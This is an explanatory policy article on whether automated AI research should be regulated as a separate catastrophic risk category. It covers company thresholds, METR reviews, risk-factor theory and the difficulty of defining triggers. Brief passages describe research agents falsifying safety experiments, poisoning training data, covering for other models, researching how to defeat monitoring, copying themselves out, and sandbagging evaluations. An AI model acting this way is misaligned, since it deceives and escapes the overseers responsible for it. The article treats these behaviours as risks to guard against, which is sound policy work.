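# Should automated AI research be regulated as its own catastrophic risk category?

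## What automated AI research is and what a risk category does

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. It ranges from a programmer asking a chatbot to fix a bug in training code to full automation, in which a laboratory's AI systems choose the experiments, run them and train the next model without needing people. No company has yet built such a laboratory. Writers also use the terms "AI R&D automation" and, where each generation of systems helps to build a better one, "recursive self-improvement".

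The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good speculated that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design an even more intelligent one. It remained theoretical for decades, but by 2026 the leading AI companies were using their own models every day to build the next ones. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, had begun to publish figures on how much they used their models this way.

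Lawmakers, scientists and companies disagree about what kind of danger automated AI research poses. Some want the law to name it as a separate catastrophic risk, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. Others think it would bring those same dangers sooner, and would regulate the dangers themselves. A third group would impose duties on the research process that are not tied to any particular danger.

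### The stages of the work, and how much of it AI does

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. Researchers first come up with ideas and choose among them. They then design experiments, mostly by writing and debugging code and putting datasets together. Next, they run the experiments. For a large training run, in which a model learns from data, this means spreading the computation over many machines, watching for signs of failure and sometimes improvising fixes. Finally, they analyse the results, including evaluations of what the new model can do, and draw on the analysis for their next ideas. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, uses six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

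Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a cruder but often more useful division between engineering and research. Engineering covers code, computing infrastructure and the supervision of training. Research needs what *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) calls "research taste", the ability to tell which experiments are worth trying. AI has advanced further in engineering, and the evidence about research taste is less clear.

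Epoch AI has a scale for the range between coding assistants and full automation. At the level where AI "leads" a task, the system completes most of it from start to finish after a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that this definition does not require the person to understand what they approve.

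The best-known figures come from Anthropic. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's report that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that its model Claude completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic introduced this second measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how computing power is used. A Reuters story carried by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, adds from the same release that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work and that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal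 platform at any one time. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured.

Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, while before June the ratio was below one. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

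These numbers come from the companies themselves and measure activity. OpenAI concedes that the volume of code is easy to gather but hard to interpret, because the tasks AI does worst will come to take up most of researchers' time and hold back everything else. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review is now the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At OpenAI, high-level planning accounts for a tiny part of what agents write, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. So the companies have automated a great deal of the labour but much less of the judgement. In December 2026, a rule limited to full automation would apply to no developer,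 while one covering any use of AI in research would apply to all of them.

### What naming a category changes

A risk category is a class of danger that a law or company framework names and gives its own tests, thresholds and duties. Biological weapons are the standard example. Fist and colleagues cite research in which AI models designed working viral genomes and outperformed human virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory protocols. When biological weapons are a risk category, someone has a duty to act on worrying findings like these.

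The developer must first test whether its model would help someone make a pathogen they could not have made alone. Virology question sets are one tool for this. The developer must also set a capability threshold in advance, a level of ability that triggers specified safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and tighter limits on use because it could not rule out that the model had passed the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it had not shown that the model had done so. The framework made the company responsible for showing that the safeguards were unnecessary, and placing that responsibility on the developer is a large part of a threshold's purpose.

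The category also determines who must be told the result, whether a regulator, an outside reviewer or the public, and who is responsible if the test was careless or the safeguards fail. Without a category, a company may do all of this voluntarily, but it may also stop, and no one is in a position to object.

Biology suits this treatment because the harm pathway, the chain of steps from the AI capability to the injury, is short and concrete. A model gives advice, a person uses it to make a pathogen, and people fall ill. Testers can work back from the illness to the advice. Defence is also slow. Chan, Winter and colleagues observe that a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

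OpenAI's figures include a well-documented case of a risk threshold in use, although it covered cybersecurity rather than automated research. On 7 August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities under the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rulebook for dangerous abilities. OpenAI then confined the model to research environments with higher security. In the following week, the allocation of graphics processors to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training and experimental workloads that the company analysed. The allocation to its other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The category worked as intended, since OpenAI put the suspect model behind stronger barriers within days. The total amount of research hardly changed, but a cyber threshold is not meant to limit it.

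Several companies already treat automated research as a risk category. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for AI self-improvement, and the Frontier Safety Framework of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets capability levels for machine-learning research. Anthropic's risk reports contain a section on "Risks from automated R&D", with an early-warning threshold, which is reviewed externally by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February 2026 report, criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey, because calibrated answers to such surveys are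 hard to get. It also criticized an argument that overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before full automation. Although the measurement was poor, Anthropic had to write down its reasoning, which allowed outsiders to find the flaws in it.

### Three positions

**A standalone category.** On this view, automated AI research deserves its own tests, thresholds and duties, regardless of what the weapons tests show. Fist and colleagues set out its supporters' two reasons. Automation could bring other dangers forward, and it could reduce human oversight, which may make those dangers worse or create new ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat automated AI research as a separate category in their company frameworks. Chan, Winter and colleagues apply this view to public policy. They ask governments to consider safety conditions for continued development and limits on how much capabilities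 may rise within a given time. Their co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki has also separately called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, favour a conditional version in which policymakers would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move people and computing power into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. This is one interpretation of "pacing", which means deliberately limiting how fast automated research advances the frontier. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI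 companies asked the US government to prepare for pacing. In a small survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk.

On one view, automated AI research is an amplifier of other risks, because it does no direct harm but hastens the arrival of models that could help someone poison people or shut down a power grid. On this view, the law should regulate the dangers those models pose, such as biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, and test every new model for them, however quickly it was developed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes close to this arrangement. It specifies four systemic risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation), and automated AI research is not among them. Supporters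 of a standalone category accept much of this premise. Chan, Winter and colleagues, for example, list biological and cyber attacks among the risks that an acceleration would bring forward. The two sides disagree about whether testing the resulting models comes early enough.

A **cross-cutting duty** applies to how a company does its research and belongs to no single domain. Under a detailed proposal from Bodkin and colleagues, an independent auditor would pick a significant piece of research, and the people responsible would have to explain it without help from an AI. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would have governments build systems for confidential reporting on matters such as the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and incidents in which an AI system subverted the research. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*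 (Kaplan, 2026) describes another such proposal, from Pachocki, in which companies would adopt common limits on general measures of model power and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and his own aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

Several of these authors hold more than one of these positions. Chan, Winter and colleagues, for example, want both reporting duties and limits. A case in which the ordinary tests find nothing helps show where the positions differ.

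### A model that passes every test

Suppose a developer trains a new model and runs the full set of weapons and cyber evaluations, and the model stays below every threshold. The developer then uses the model only inside the company, a practice known as internal deployment, and its researchers soon do a year's work in six months.

The case is invented but close to reality. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders cannot check much of the basis for that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative.

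Under a standalone category, the doubling itself counts as a test result. If the threshold is at or below a doubling, the developer has to notify whoever the rule names and adopt the safeguards it prescribes, perhaps tighter security for the model and closer monitoring of its research agents. The developer might also have to slow down. These requirements would apply even though nobody had shown that the model could hurt anyone, and the effort would be wasted if the faster research turned out to be harmless.

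If the law treats automated AI research as an amplifier of other risks, the developer has no new duties until there is a successor model to test. Suppose automation means that a model able to help with biological weapons is two years away instead of four, but vaccine plants still take as long to build. The developer could test each model on time, obey every rule and still produce the dangerous one before anyone is ready. Defenders of the amplifier approach can reply that the remedy is to test more often, set thresholds with a wider margin and spend more on defences now, none of which requires a category for research speed.

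A cross-cutting duty would have applied before the model existed, so the developer would already be filing its figures and would report the doubled pace in its next return. Auditors would ask the engineers to explain what the agents built. If the engineers could, the work would continue at twice the old pace, because speed alone wouldn't trigger any restriction. If they couldn't, the affected part of the work would stop, as it would have at the old pace.

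Suppose the developer instead doubles its speed by hiring several times as many human researchers and buying the chips they need, with no help from AI. The dangerous successor arrives just as early, yet hardly anyone would call the hiring a catastrophic risk. Someone who wants a standalone category has to explain why the automated doubling is different. One answer is that a better model can go straight back into the research and produce the next speed-up, which a new employee cannot do. The other is that automation may leave fewer people in a position to notice when something has gone wrong, while hiring adds more.

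## Hazard or risk factor

People who call automated AI research an amplifier make a claim about what causes harm. Disaster planners and safety engineers have long distinguished things that do harm from things that make harm more likely, and their terms make the claim easier to examine.

### Definitions

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the terminology of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) in 2017. UNDRR's *Hazard* defines a hazard as a "process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause loss of life", injury, property damage or certain other harms. Examples include earthquakes, viruses and dam failures. UNDRR classes deforestation and soil degradation as processes that may drive hazards but are not hazards themselves. UNDRR's *Underlying disaster risk drivers* (2017) adds to this group conditions that leave people more exposed, more vulnerable or less able to cope,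 such as poverty and unplanned urban growth. UNDRR also calls these processes and conditions "underlying disaster risk factors".

PreventionWeb's *Hazard* expresses the relationship as a product:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

In a flood, the hazard is the water, exposure is the number of people living on the flood plain, and vulnerability depends on how well their houses withstand the water. If any of the three is zero, so is the risk. Faster AI research could increase the hazard by producing dangerous models sooner, and increase vulnerability by leaving less time to build defences.

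The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has broader terms. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) defines a "risk source" as anything that could give rise to risk, alone or in combination with something else. ISO's companion vocabulary, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Risk Management* (2022), defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm" and notes that a hazard can be a risk source. It also defines a "risk driver" as a factor with a major influence on risk, but has no entry for "risk factor". Automated AI research easily counts as a risk source, because it only has to contribute to risk in combination with other things. Whether it is also a hazard is less clear.

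As a working distinction, a hazard can itself cause harm, while a risk factor makes harm from hazards more likely or worse. Even the bodies that define these terms find the distinction hard to apply consistently. UNDRR, for example, lists pandemics among the drivers of risk but counts the viruses that cause them as hazards. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) applies the ISO terms to AI and acknowledges that separating hazards from other risk sources is somewhat subjective. In Chin's account of biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. But the model causes no harm until a person acts on its advice. If it still counts as the hazard, an analyst could apply the same label to the research that produced it.

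### Measuring a factor's contribution

The philosopher Toby Ord developed a more exact version of the idea in *The Precipice* (2020). The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Ord's term *existential risk factor* defines it as a factor that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. A security factor reduces that probability.

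Ord explained how to measure a factor in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Imagine a button that removes the factor from the coming century and leaves everything else in place. The factor's contribution is the difference between two probabilities:

contribution = P(catastrophe as things are) − P(catastrophe with the factor removed)

Ord's own example is war between great powers. He put the total existential risk over the century at about one in six and guessed that removing the prospect of such a war would eliminate a tenth of that risk, or about one in 60. That reduction is well above his estimate of the risk from asteroids, which could destroy humanity directly. His method puts risks and risk factors on the same scale, where a factor can rank above a hazard.

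The same subtraction works for smaller catastrophes. In the earlier case, automation brings a model that can help with biological weapons in two years instead of four. Suppose that defences will be ready in year five, and that the risk of a catastrophic attack is 1% in each year when the model exists without the defences and zero in every other year. All these numbers are invented.

| Case | Model arrives | Defences ready | Unprotected years | Total risk |
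|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research | Year 2 | Year 5 | 3 | 3% |
| No automated research | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 | 1% |
| Automated research, faster defences | Year 2 | Year 3 | 1 | 1% |
| No automated research, faster defences | Year 4 | Year 3 | 0 | 0% |

Automated research contributes two percentage points of risk, the difference between the first two rows. The slowness of the defences also contributes two points, the difference between the first row and the third. These contributions add up to four points, more than the total risk of three, because the two factors overlap. Removing either one eliminates two unprotected years, which leaves only one year that removing the other could eliminate. Ord makes the same point about contributions in general. So even if automated research accounts for two thirds of a risk, other measures may be able to remove more than the remaining third.

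The result also depends on what the button removes. In the table, a world without automated research still has human researchers, who build the same model two years later. If the button stopped all AI research, the contribution would be three points. Anyone who quotes a figure for the danger of automation has to say which world they are comparing with the present one.

Some people doubt that the distinction means much. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, the opening post of an online discussion, points out that the probabilistic link between the two runs both ways. If a war makes a catastrophic pandemic more likely, then learning that such a pandemic has happened makes it more likely that there was a war. That is true, but Ord's button involves an intervention, and intervening on an effect doesn't change its cause. Keeping drunk people out of cars reduces crashes, but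 repairing the cars afterwards doesn't make the drivers sober. A reply to the post makes a similar argument about causation, and adds that what counts as a factor depends on the problem someone is working on. A specialist in biological weapons may regard war as an outside factor, while someone trying to prevent nuclear war may regard bioterrorism as one. Similarly, a health ministry could reasonably treat AI research as background while the agency that supervises AI companies treats it as the main problem.

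### The subtraction test

In the invented example, all the extra risk comes from the model arriving before the defences. If the defences were ready by year two, automated research would add no risk. This suggests a general test, which is whether faster AI research would still do harm if every downstream domain were perfectly safeguarded, so that nobody could release a pathogen or shut down a power grid and no AI system could escape human control. If it would not, it is purely a risk factor for those dangers.

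Drink-driving is clearly a risk factor under this test. Alcohol slows a driver's reactions and impairs their judgement, but the collision causes the injury. If cars could not crash, driving drunk would be no more dangerous than driving sober.

Bank leverage, the use of borrowed money to buy assets, is a similar case. A bank that has borrowed $95 of its $100 in assets is insolvent once those assets lose more than $5 in value, while a bank that has borrowed $80 can absorb a loss of $20. If assets never lost value, neither bank would become insolvent. Leverage also amplifies gains. A $5 rise doubles the first bank's own stake and adds a quarter to the second's. In this respect, leverage is more like AI research than drink-driving is. People want faster research because it could bring forward new medicines, but it could also bring forward new weapons.

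Great-power war can be a hazard or a risk factor, depending on the size of the harm. When the harm in question is millions of deaths, war is plainly a hazard, because conventional armies could kill that many people without nuclear or biological weapons, as they did in the First World War. For human extinction, Ord treats it as a risk factor, mainly because hostile countries cooperate less on other threats and build more weapons. UNDRR leaves armed conflict out of its definition of hazard despite the harm it causes, noting that international humanitarian law and national legislation apply to it.

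The view that automated AI research amplifies other risks has mixed support. It fits biological weapons and cyberattacks well, because with perfect defences in place it would not matter how early the dangerous models arrived. People can also build vaccines, air filters and hardened power grids without changing how AI companies do research.

Loss of control is different, because most of the safeguards are inside the research process. People have to check the training data, monitor the agents that run the experiments and test new models for deception. Assuming that these safeguards are perfect means assuming that automated AI research is already safe. The test therefore can't show that a government could deal with loss of control without regulating the research process.

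Some harms might remain even then. People could stop understanding AI systems even if those systems never misbehave, or a single company could gain enormous power through a lead in research. If these are catastrophic harms in their own right, automated AI research does more than amplify other risks. OpenAI's framework makes a related distinction between capabilities that worsen existing threats and capabilities that create new ones.

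### Risks from automation and risks from speed

The question is difficult partly because "automated AI research" refers both to a way of working and to the rapid progress that might follow from it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from industry, academia, civil society and policymaking in several jurisdictions.

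One group of risks comes from handing AI research to AI agents, and these risks could arise even if AI improves slowly. An agent with goals its developers never intended might falsify a safety experiment, plant dangerous material in training data or fail to report another model's bad behaviour. It might also use the company's computers for unauthorized work, such as research on how to defeat the monitoring. A rogue employee could direct agents to do some of the same things.

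The other group comes from rapid improvement. Clymer and colleagues call it "adaptation lag" when safety measures and government action fall behind what AI can do. They also worry about proliferation, because thieves could steal a system that can improve itself, or the system could copy itself out of the company. It might not be very dangerous when it leaked, but it could become so after months or years of further improvement.

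The paper gives each group its own threshold. A company reaches the threshold for automation when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. The threshold for speed is reached when agents could develop catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, using less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training and help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. "Catastrophic" here means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues think AI may never cross this second threshold. They describe both thresholds as communication tools to help people prepare, not as triggers for action.

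The recommended safeguards also differ. Before the automation threshold, developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power. Before the speed threshold, they should be ready to tell their governments promptly about catastrophic risks and to protect their software from theft, including by the AI systems themselves.

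This division clarifies the earlier example of the developer that doubled its pace of research by hiring more people. That company would face the same adaptation lag as an automated one, but not the risks of delegating research to agents. A rule aimed at speed should therefore cover both companies, while a rule aimed at automation should cover only the automated one. The amplifier view is mostly right about the risks from speed, but it fits sabotage by research agents less well.

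### Researchers who call it a "meta risk"

Many AI researchers see automated research as an amplifier and are very worried about it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

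Eighteen of the transcripts contained what the study calls a "meta risk" concern, that automation would amplify all the other risks from AI. One participant said, "It just speeds up other threat models." Seventeen transcripts contained the fear that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Concentration of power came up in six transcripts, as did the loss of jobs or human relevance. A transcript could contain several concerns.

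Field and colleagues report that 20 of 25 people ranked the risk highly and 18 described it as a meta risk, but not how many did both. The two groups must share at least 13 people, so at least half of the sample called automated research an amplifier and still gave it high priority.

The study is weaker evidence about AI researchers in general. The team invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed. Seven participants came from a literature search for phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", and eight from conference workshops on related subjects. The other ten were recommended by earlier participants or were contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers, which also funded the study. The team looked for people who disagreed, and 16 transcripts included technical doubts about explosive growth, but people who had already thought about the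 subject were still much more likely to be included.

One author identified the interview themes alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same ones. The team also used the AI model Claude to help classify participants' positions for the study's charts. One question's wording may also have encouraged the "meta risk" answer, since interviewers asked about risks arising from automated research or ways in which it might be "significantly amplifying other risks". The interviews show that experienced researchers hold this view and how they explain it, but they can't establish what share of the field agrees.

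Almost all participants favoured more transparency, but they disagreed about "red lines", limits that, if crossed, should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Some thought fixed limits would block harmless progress or be impossible to enforce.

### Whether a risk factor can be regulated

Even if the amplifier view is completely right about causes, it does not follow that the law should leave the research alone. That conclusion also requires the premise that only hazards are proper objects of regulation, and drink-driving shows that this premise is false. A driver over the legal limit commits an offence even if they get home without incident. Governments also require seat belts and build safer roads, but they do not rely on those measures alone.

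Drink-driving is a good target for practical reasons. Police can measure alcohol on a driver's breath before anyone is hurt, the driver can choose not to drive, and a fatal crash can't be undone. Regulators limit bank leverage for another reason. They rarely know which loans will go bad, so they require banks to fund enough of their assets with their own money to absorb losses from any source. Someone who thinks the present list of AI dangers is incomplete could make the same case for limits on automated research, because a rule that limits a common factor also gives some protection against dangers nobody has listed.

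ISO's vocabulary is just as flexible. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists ways to treat a risk, including removing its source, changing its likelihood or consequences, and avoiding the activity that creates it. All of these are available whether or not the thing in question is a hazard.

The drink-driving example shows that regulating a risk factor can make sense, but many risk factors are poor targets. UNDRR's list of drivers includes poverty and demographic change, and a capability threshold would make no sense for either. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord called his own concept dangerous because almost anything people already consider important, such as better education, can be said to affect existential risk, and effort may drift away from specific dangers that few people work on. A lawmaker who wanted to regulate everything that speeds up AI would have to include cheap electricity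 and mathematics degrees. Supporters of a standalone category need a reason to single out automation, and the risks of delegating research to agents are a better reason than speed alone.

The evidence is also much thinner than it is for alcohol. Researchers can compare drivers' blood alcohol levels with records of many crashes. No comparable records exist for automated AI research, so any figure for its contribution to catastrophic risk is a guess. Banning drunk driving also sacrifices little of value, while slowing AI research would delay its benefits along with its dangers. These differences make the case for regulation harder to prove, though they don't show that regulation would be wrong.

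Showing that automated AI research is a hazard in its own right would also not show that it needs its own catastrophic risk category. Some hazards, such as kitchen knives, have no such category in any country, and existing rules might already deal with automated AI research well enough.

In the invented example, a government could remove the same two percentage points of risk by going without automated research or by having the defences ready two years sooner. Calling the research a risk factor is no reason to prefer either option. If the defences can't be built faster, the government can only regulate the research. If they can, it still needs enough warning that the model will arrive in year two rather than year four.

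## The difficulty of defining automated AI research in a rule

To give a government such warning, a rule needs a trigger that an official can apply to a particular company on a particular day. The phrase "automated AI research" covers too wide a range of work to serve as that trigger. Lawmakers could instead base it on what a model can do, how a company uses it, how much of the work it does, or how much AI progress speeds up. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried all four approaches.

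### The companies' wordings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for "AI self-improvement". A model reaches the lower one, High, when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had gained a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" since 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security. The upper threshold, Critical, represents full automation. A model reaches it either by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, or by meeting a lagging indicator based on the speed of progress. To meet the lagging indicator, the model must cause a generational improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. At Critical, OpenAI would halt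 development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, also sets a threshold that can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", for which Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities improving at double the rate it would see without much help from AI, and at double the fastest such rate it has recorded over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to still faster progress.

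By the time it crosses its threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work, have AI search the logs for sabotage and other problems, and publish its findings, subject to outside review. Crossing the threshold does not in itself stop development, which the company promises to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead.

### Why doubled productivity is not doubled progress

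Anthropic explains "double the rate of progress" with an example. In an ordinary year, a developer might use three times as much computing power and make its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scale-up". Two ordinary years would bring an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9), so a developer that has doubled its rate of progress achieves that in one year.

Now suppose AI doubles the pace of work on algorithms while the company buys chips as before. The algorithms improve ninefold in a year instead of threefold, but computing power still triples.

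| Case | Computing power | Algorithms | Effective scale-up | Ordinary years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Algorithmic progress twice as fast | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Algorithmic progress three times as fast | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

In this example, progress on algorithms has to triple before overall progress doubles. Tripling researchers' productivity would achieve that only if algorithms improved in proportion, and Anthropic warns that doubling the inputs may not double the rate of improvement. If a researcher spends two days writing code and three days waiting for an experiment, doubling the speed of coding cuts the project from five days to four. A company could therefore truthfully report that AI had doubled its engineers' output and still be well short of the threshold.

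### What a regulator could observe

A capability threshold would rely on test results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues list tests in which models replicate published research or pick which ideas to try. These can give a warning before a company hands any work to a model. But most existing tests cover software engineering, and scores depend on the tools a model has, so a company could keep a model's score down by giving it poor tools. A model might also underperform on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging.

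Tests also stop being informative once models do well on all of them. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), this had happened to most of Anthropic's autonomy tests by February, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The employees judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer, "unlikely", covered every probability below 50%. Five people at first gave other answers, but after Anthropic followed up with them, 15 of the 16 had chosen "unlikely" and one had never answered directly. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was very low, but relied on other evidence, including months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of science.

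Thresholds based on use are easier to audit. Anthropic already has one, which requires its risk reports to cover any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A regulator could inspect what Chan, Padarath and colleagues call permission lists, which set out what AI systems may do without human approval, and check how much computing power goes to research agents. However, the rule would not cover a highly capable model that a company had not yet put to work, even though a thief could steal and use it. A company could also keep its research from counting as "fully autonomous" by paying someone to approve whatever the agents propose.

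AI's share of research work is hard to measure because research has no natural unit. Regulators could count lines of code, but Anthropic says that an eightfold rise in lines per engineer per day almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. They could use the share of the research budget spent on computing, but that also rises when chips get more expensive. OpenAI's High threshold instead compares the model with a hypothetical assistant, a capable human engineer for each researcher. This is closer to what matters, but regulators cannot observe how productive the researchers would have been with those engineers.

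A threshold based on the speed of AI progress would most closely match the concern about adaptation lag. A regulator could track scores on a broad index of AI capabilities, or how much less computing power developers need to reach a given score. But the measured speed depends heavily on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main estimate, based on Anthropic's own index, was 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. If a rule applied once the rate doubled, a company that could choose the index and the baseline could probably choose whether the rule applied to it.

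### Hard cases

The table applies a simple version of each line to six activities that a rule might catch or miss.

| Activity | Could the AI do a research engineer's job? | Does it work without step-by-step approval? | Does it do most of the work? | Does AI progress double? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler optimisation | Not necessarily | Yes, if compilers count as AI research | No | Very unlikely |
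| Automated hyperparameter search | No | Yes | Yes, if the unit is experiments | No |
| Synthetic training data | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, if the unit is data | Unclear |
| AI-assisted chip design | Not necessarily | Yes, if chips count as AI research | No | Possibly, through computing power |
| University group with coding agents | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the unit is code | No |
| AI that does only safety research | Yes | Yes | Depends on what else the company does | No |

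A compiler turns the code that programmers write into instructions for a chip. If an AI system improved a compiler, every training run could become cheaper, but video games and weather forecasts would also run faster. A company could avoid a rule that covered only work intended for AI development by describing the project as general software. But a rule that covered anything that makes training cheaper would reach a large part of the software industry.

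Hyperparameter search, which is older than modern chatbots, is a form of automated AI research. A program tries many settings for a training run, such as how strongly the model adjusts to each batch of data, and keeps the ones that work best. Nobody proposes to treat this as a catastrophic risk, and an exemption for simple search programs would work at first. But a developer could put a language model in charge of the search, then let it edit the training code, and then let it decide what to test next, with no obvious step at which the exemption should end.

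Chan, Padarath and colleagues use a definition of AI research that includes synthetic data, which a model writes for other models to learn from. A model that writes most of its successor's training data may influence the successor more than a coding agent does, even if it makes no research decisions. A rule that counts code would not capture this influence.

Chip design causes a different problem. If an AI system helps a chip company design a faster processor that AI developers then buy, AI has sped up AI progress. But Anthropic's policy treats computing power as an alternative to automation in explaining faster progress, so the gain would count as evidence against an automated speed-up.

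A rule based on whether research uses AI, or on the share of the work AI does, needs an exemption for small projects. The three students in the university group, whose coding agents write nearly all their code, may have automated more of their research than Anthropic has, but they don't have the computing power to train a frontier model. Lawmakers could spare them by exempting anyone below a certain amount of training compute, although that limit would then largely determine who is covered.

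AI that does only safety research is the hardest case. Chan, Padarath and colleagues include safety and security work in AI research, and a rule that did the same might slow down work its supporters want more of. Exempting safety research would encourage companies to relabel other projects as safety work, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its value as a product. Whether to exempt it depends on the purpose of the rule. A rule meant to address the speed of AI research could reasonably leave safety research out, but one meant to address the delegation of research to AI would need to cover it, since an agent that runs safety tests is well placed to falsify the results.

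### Measurable lines and the event people fear

People fear that AI systems will improve AI systems in a way that compounds until nobody can keep up. The more precisely a regulator can measure a threshold, the less of this process the threshold tends to capture. Code is easy to count, but the count is weak evidence of compounding. A "superhuman research-scientist agent" is much closer to what people fear, but OpenAI names no test for one, even though its framework requires every category of this kind to be measurable.

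Anthropic attempted a compromise in its August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, describes CoBench, a test in which a model has to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The company's best internal model succeeded on 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. An auditor could check this score, but a model might become excellent at diagnosing old problems and remain poor at deciding which new ones deserve attention, especially if its developer trained it on similar tasks.

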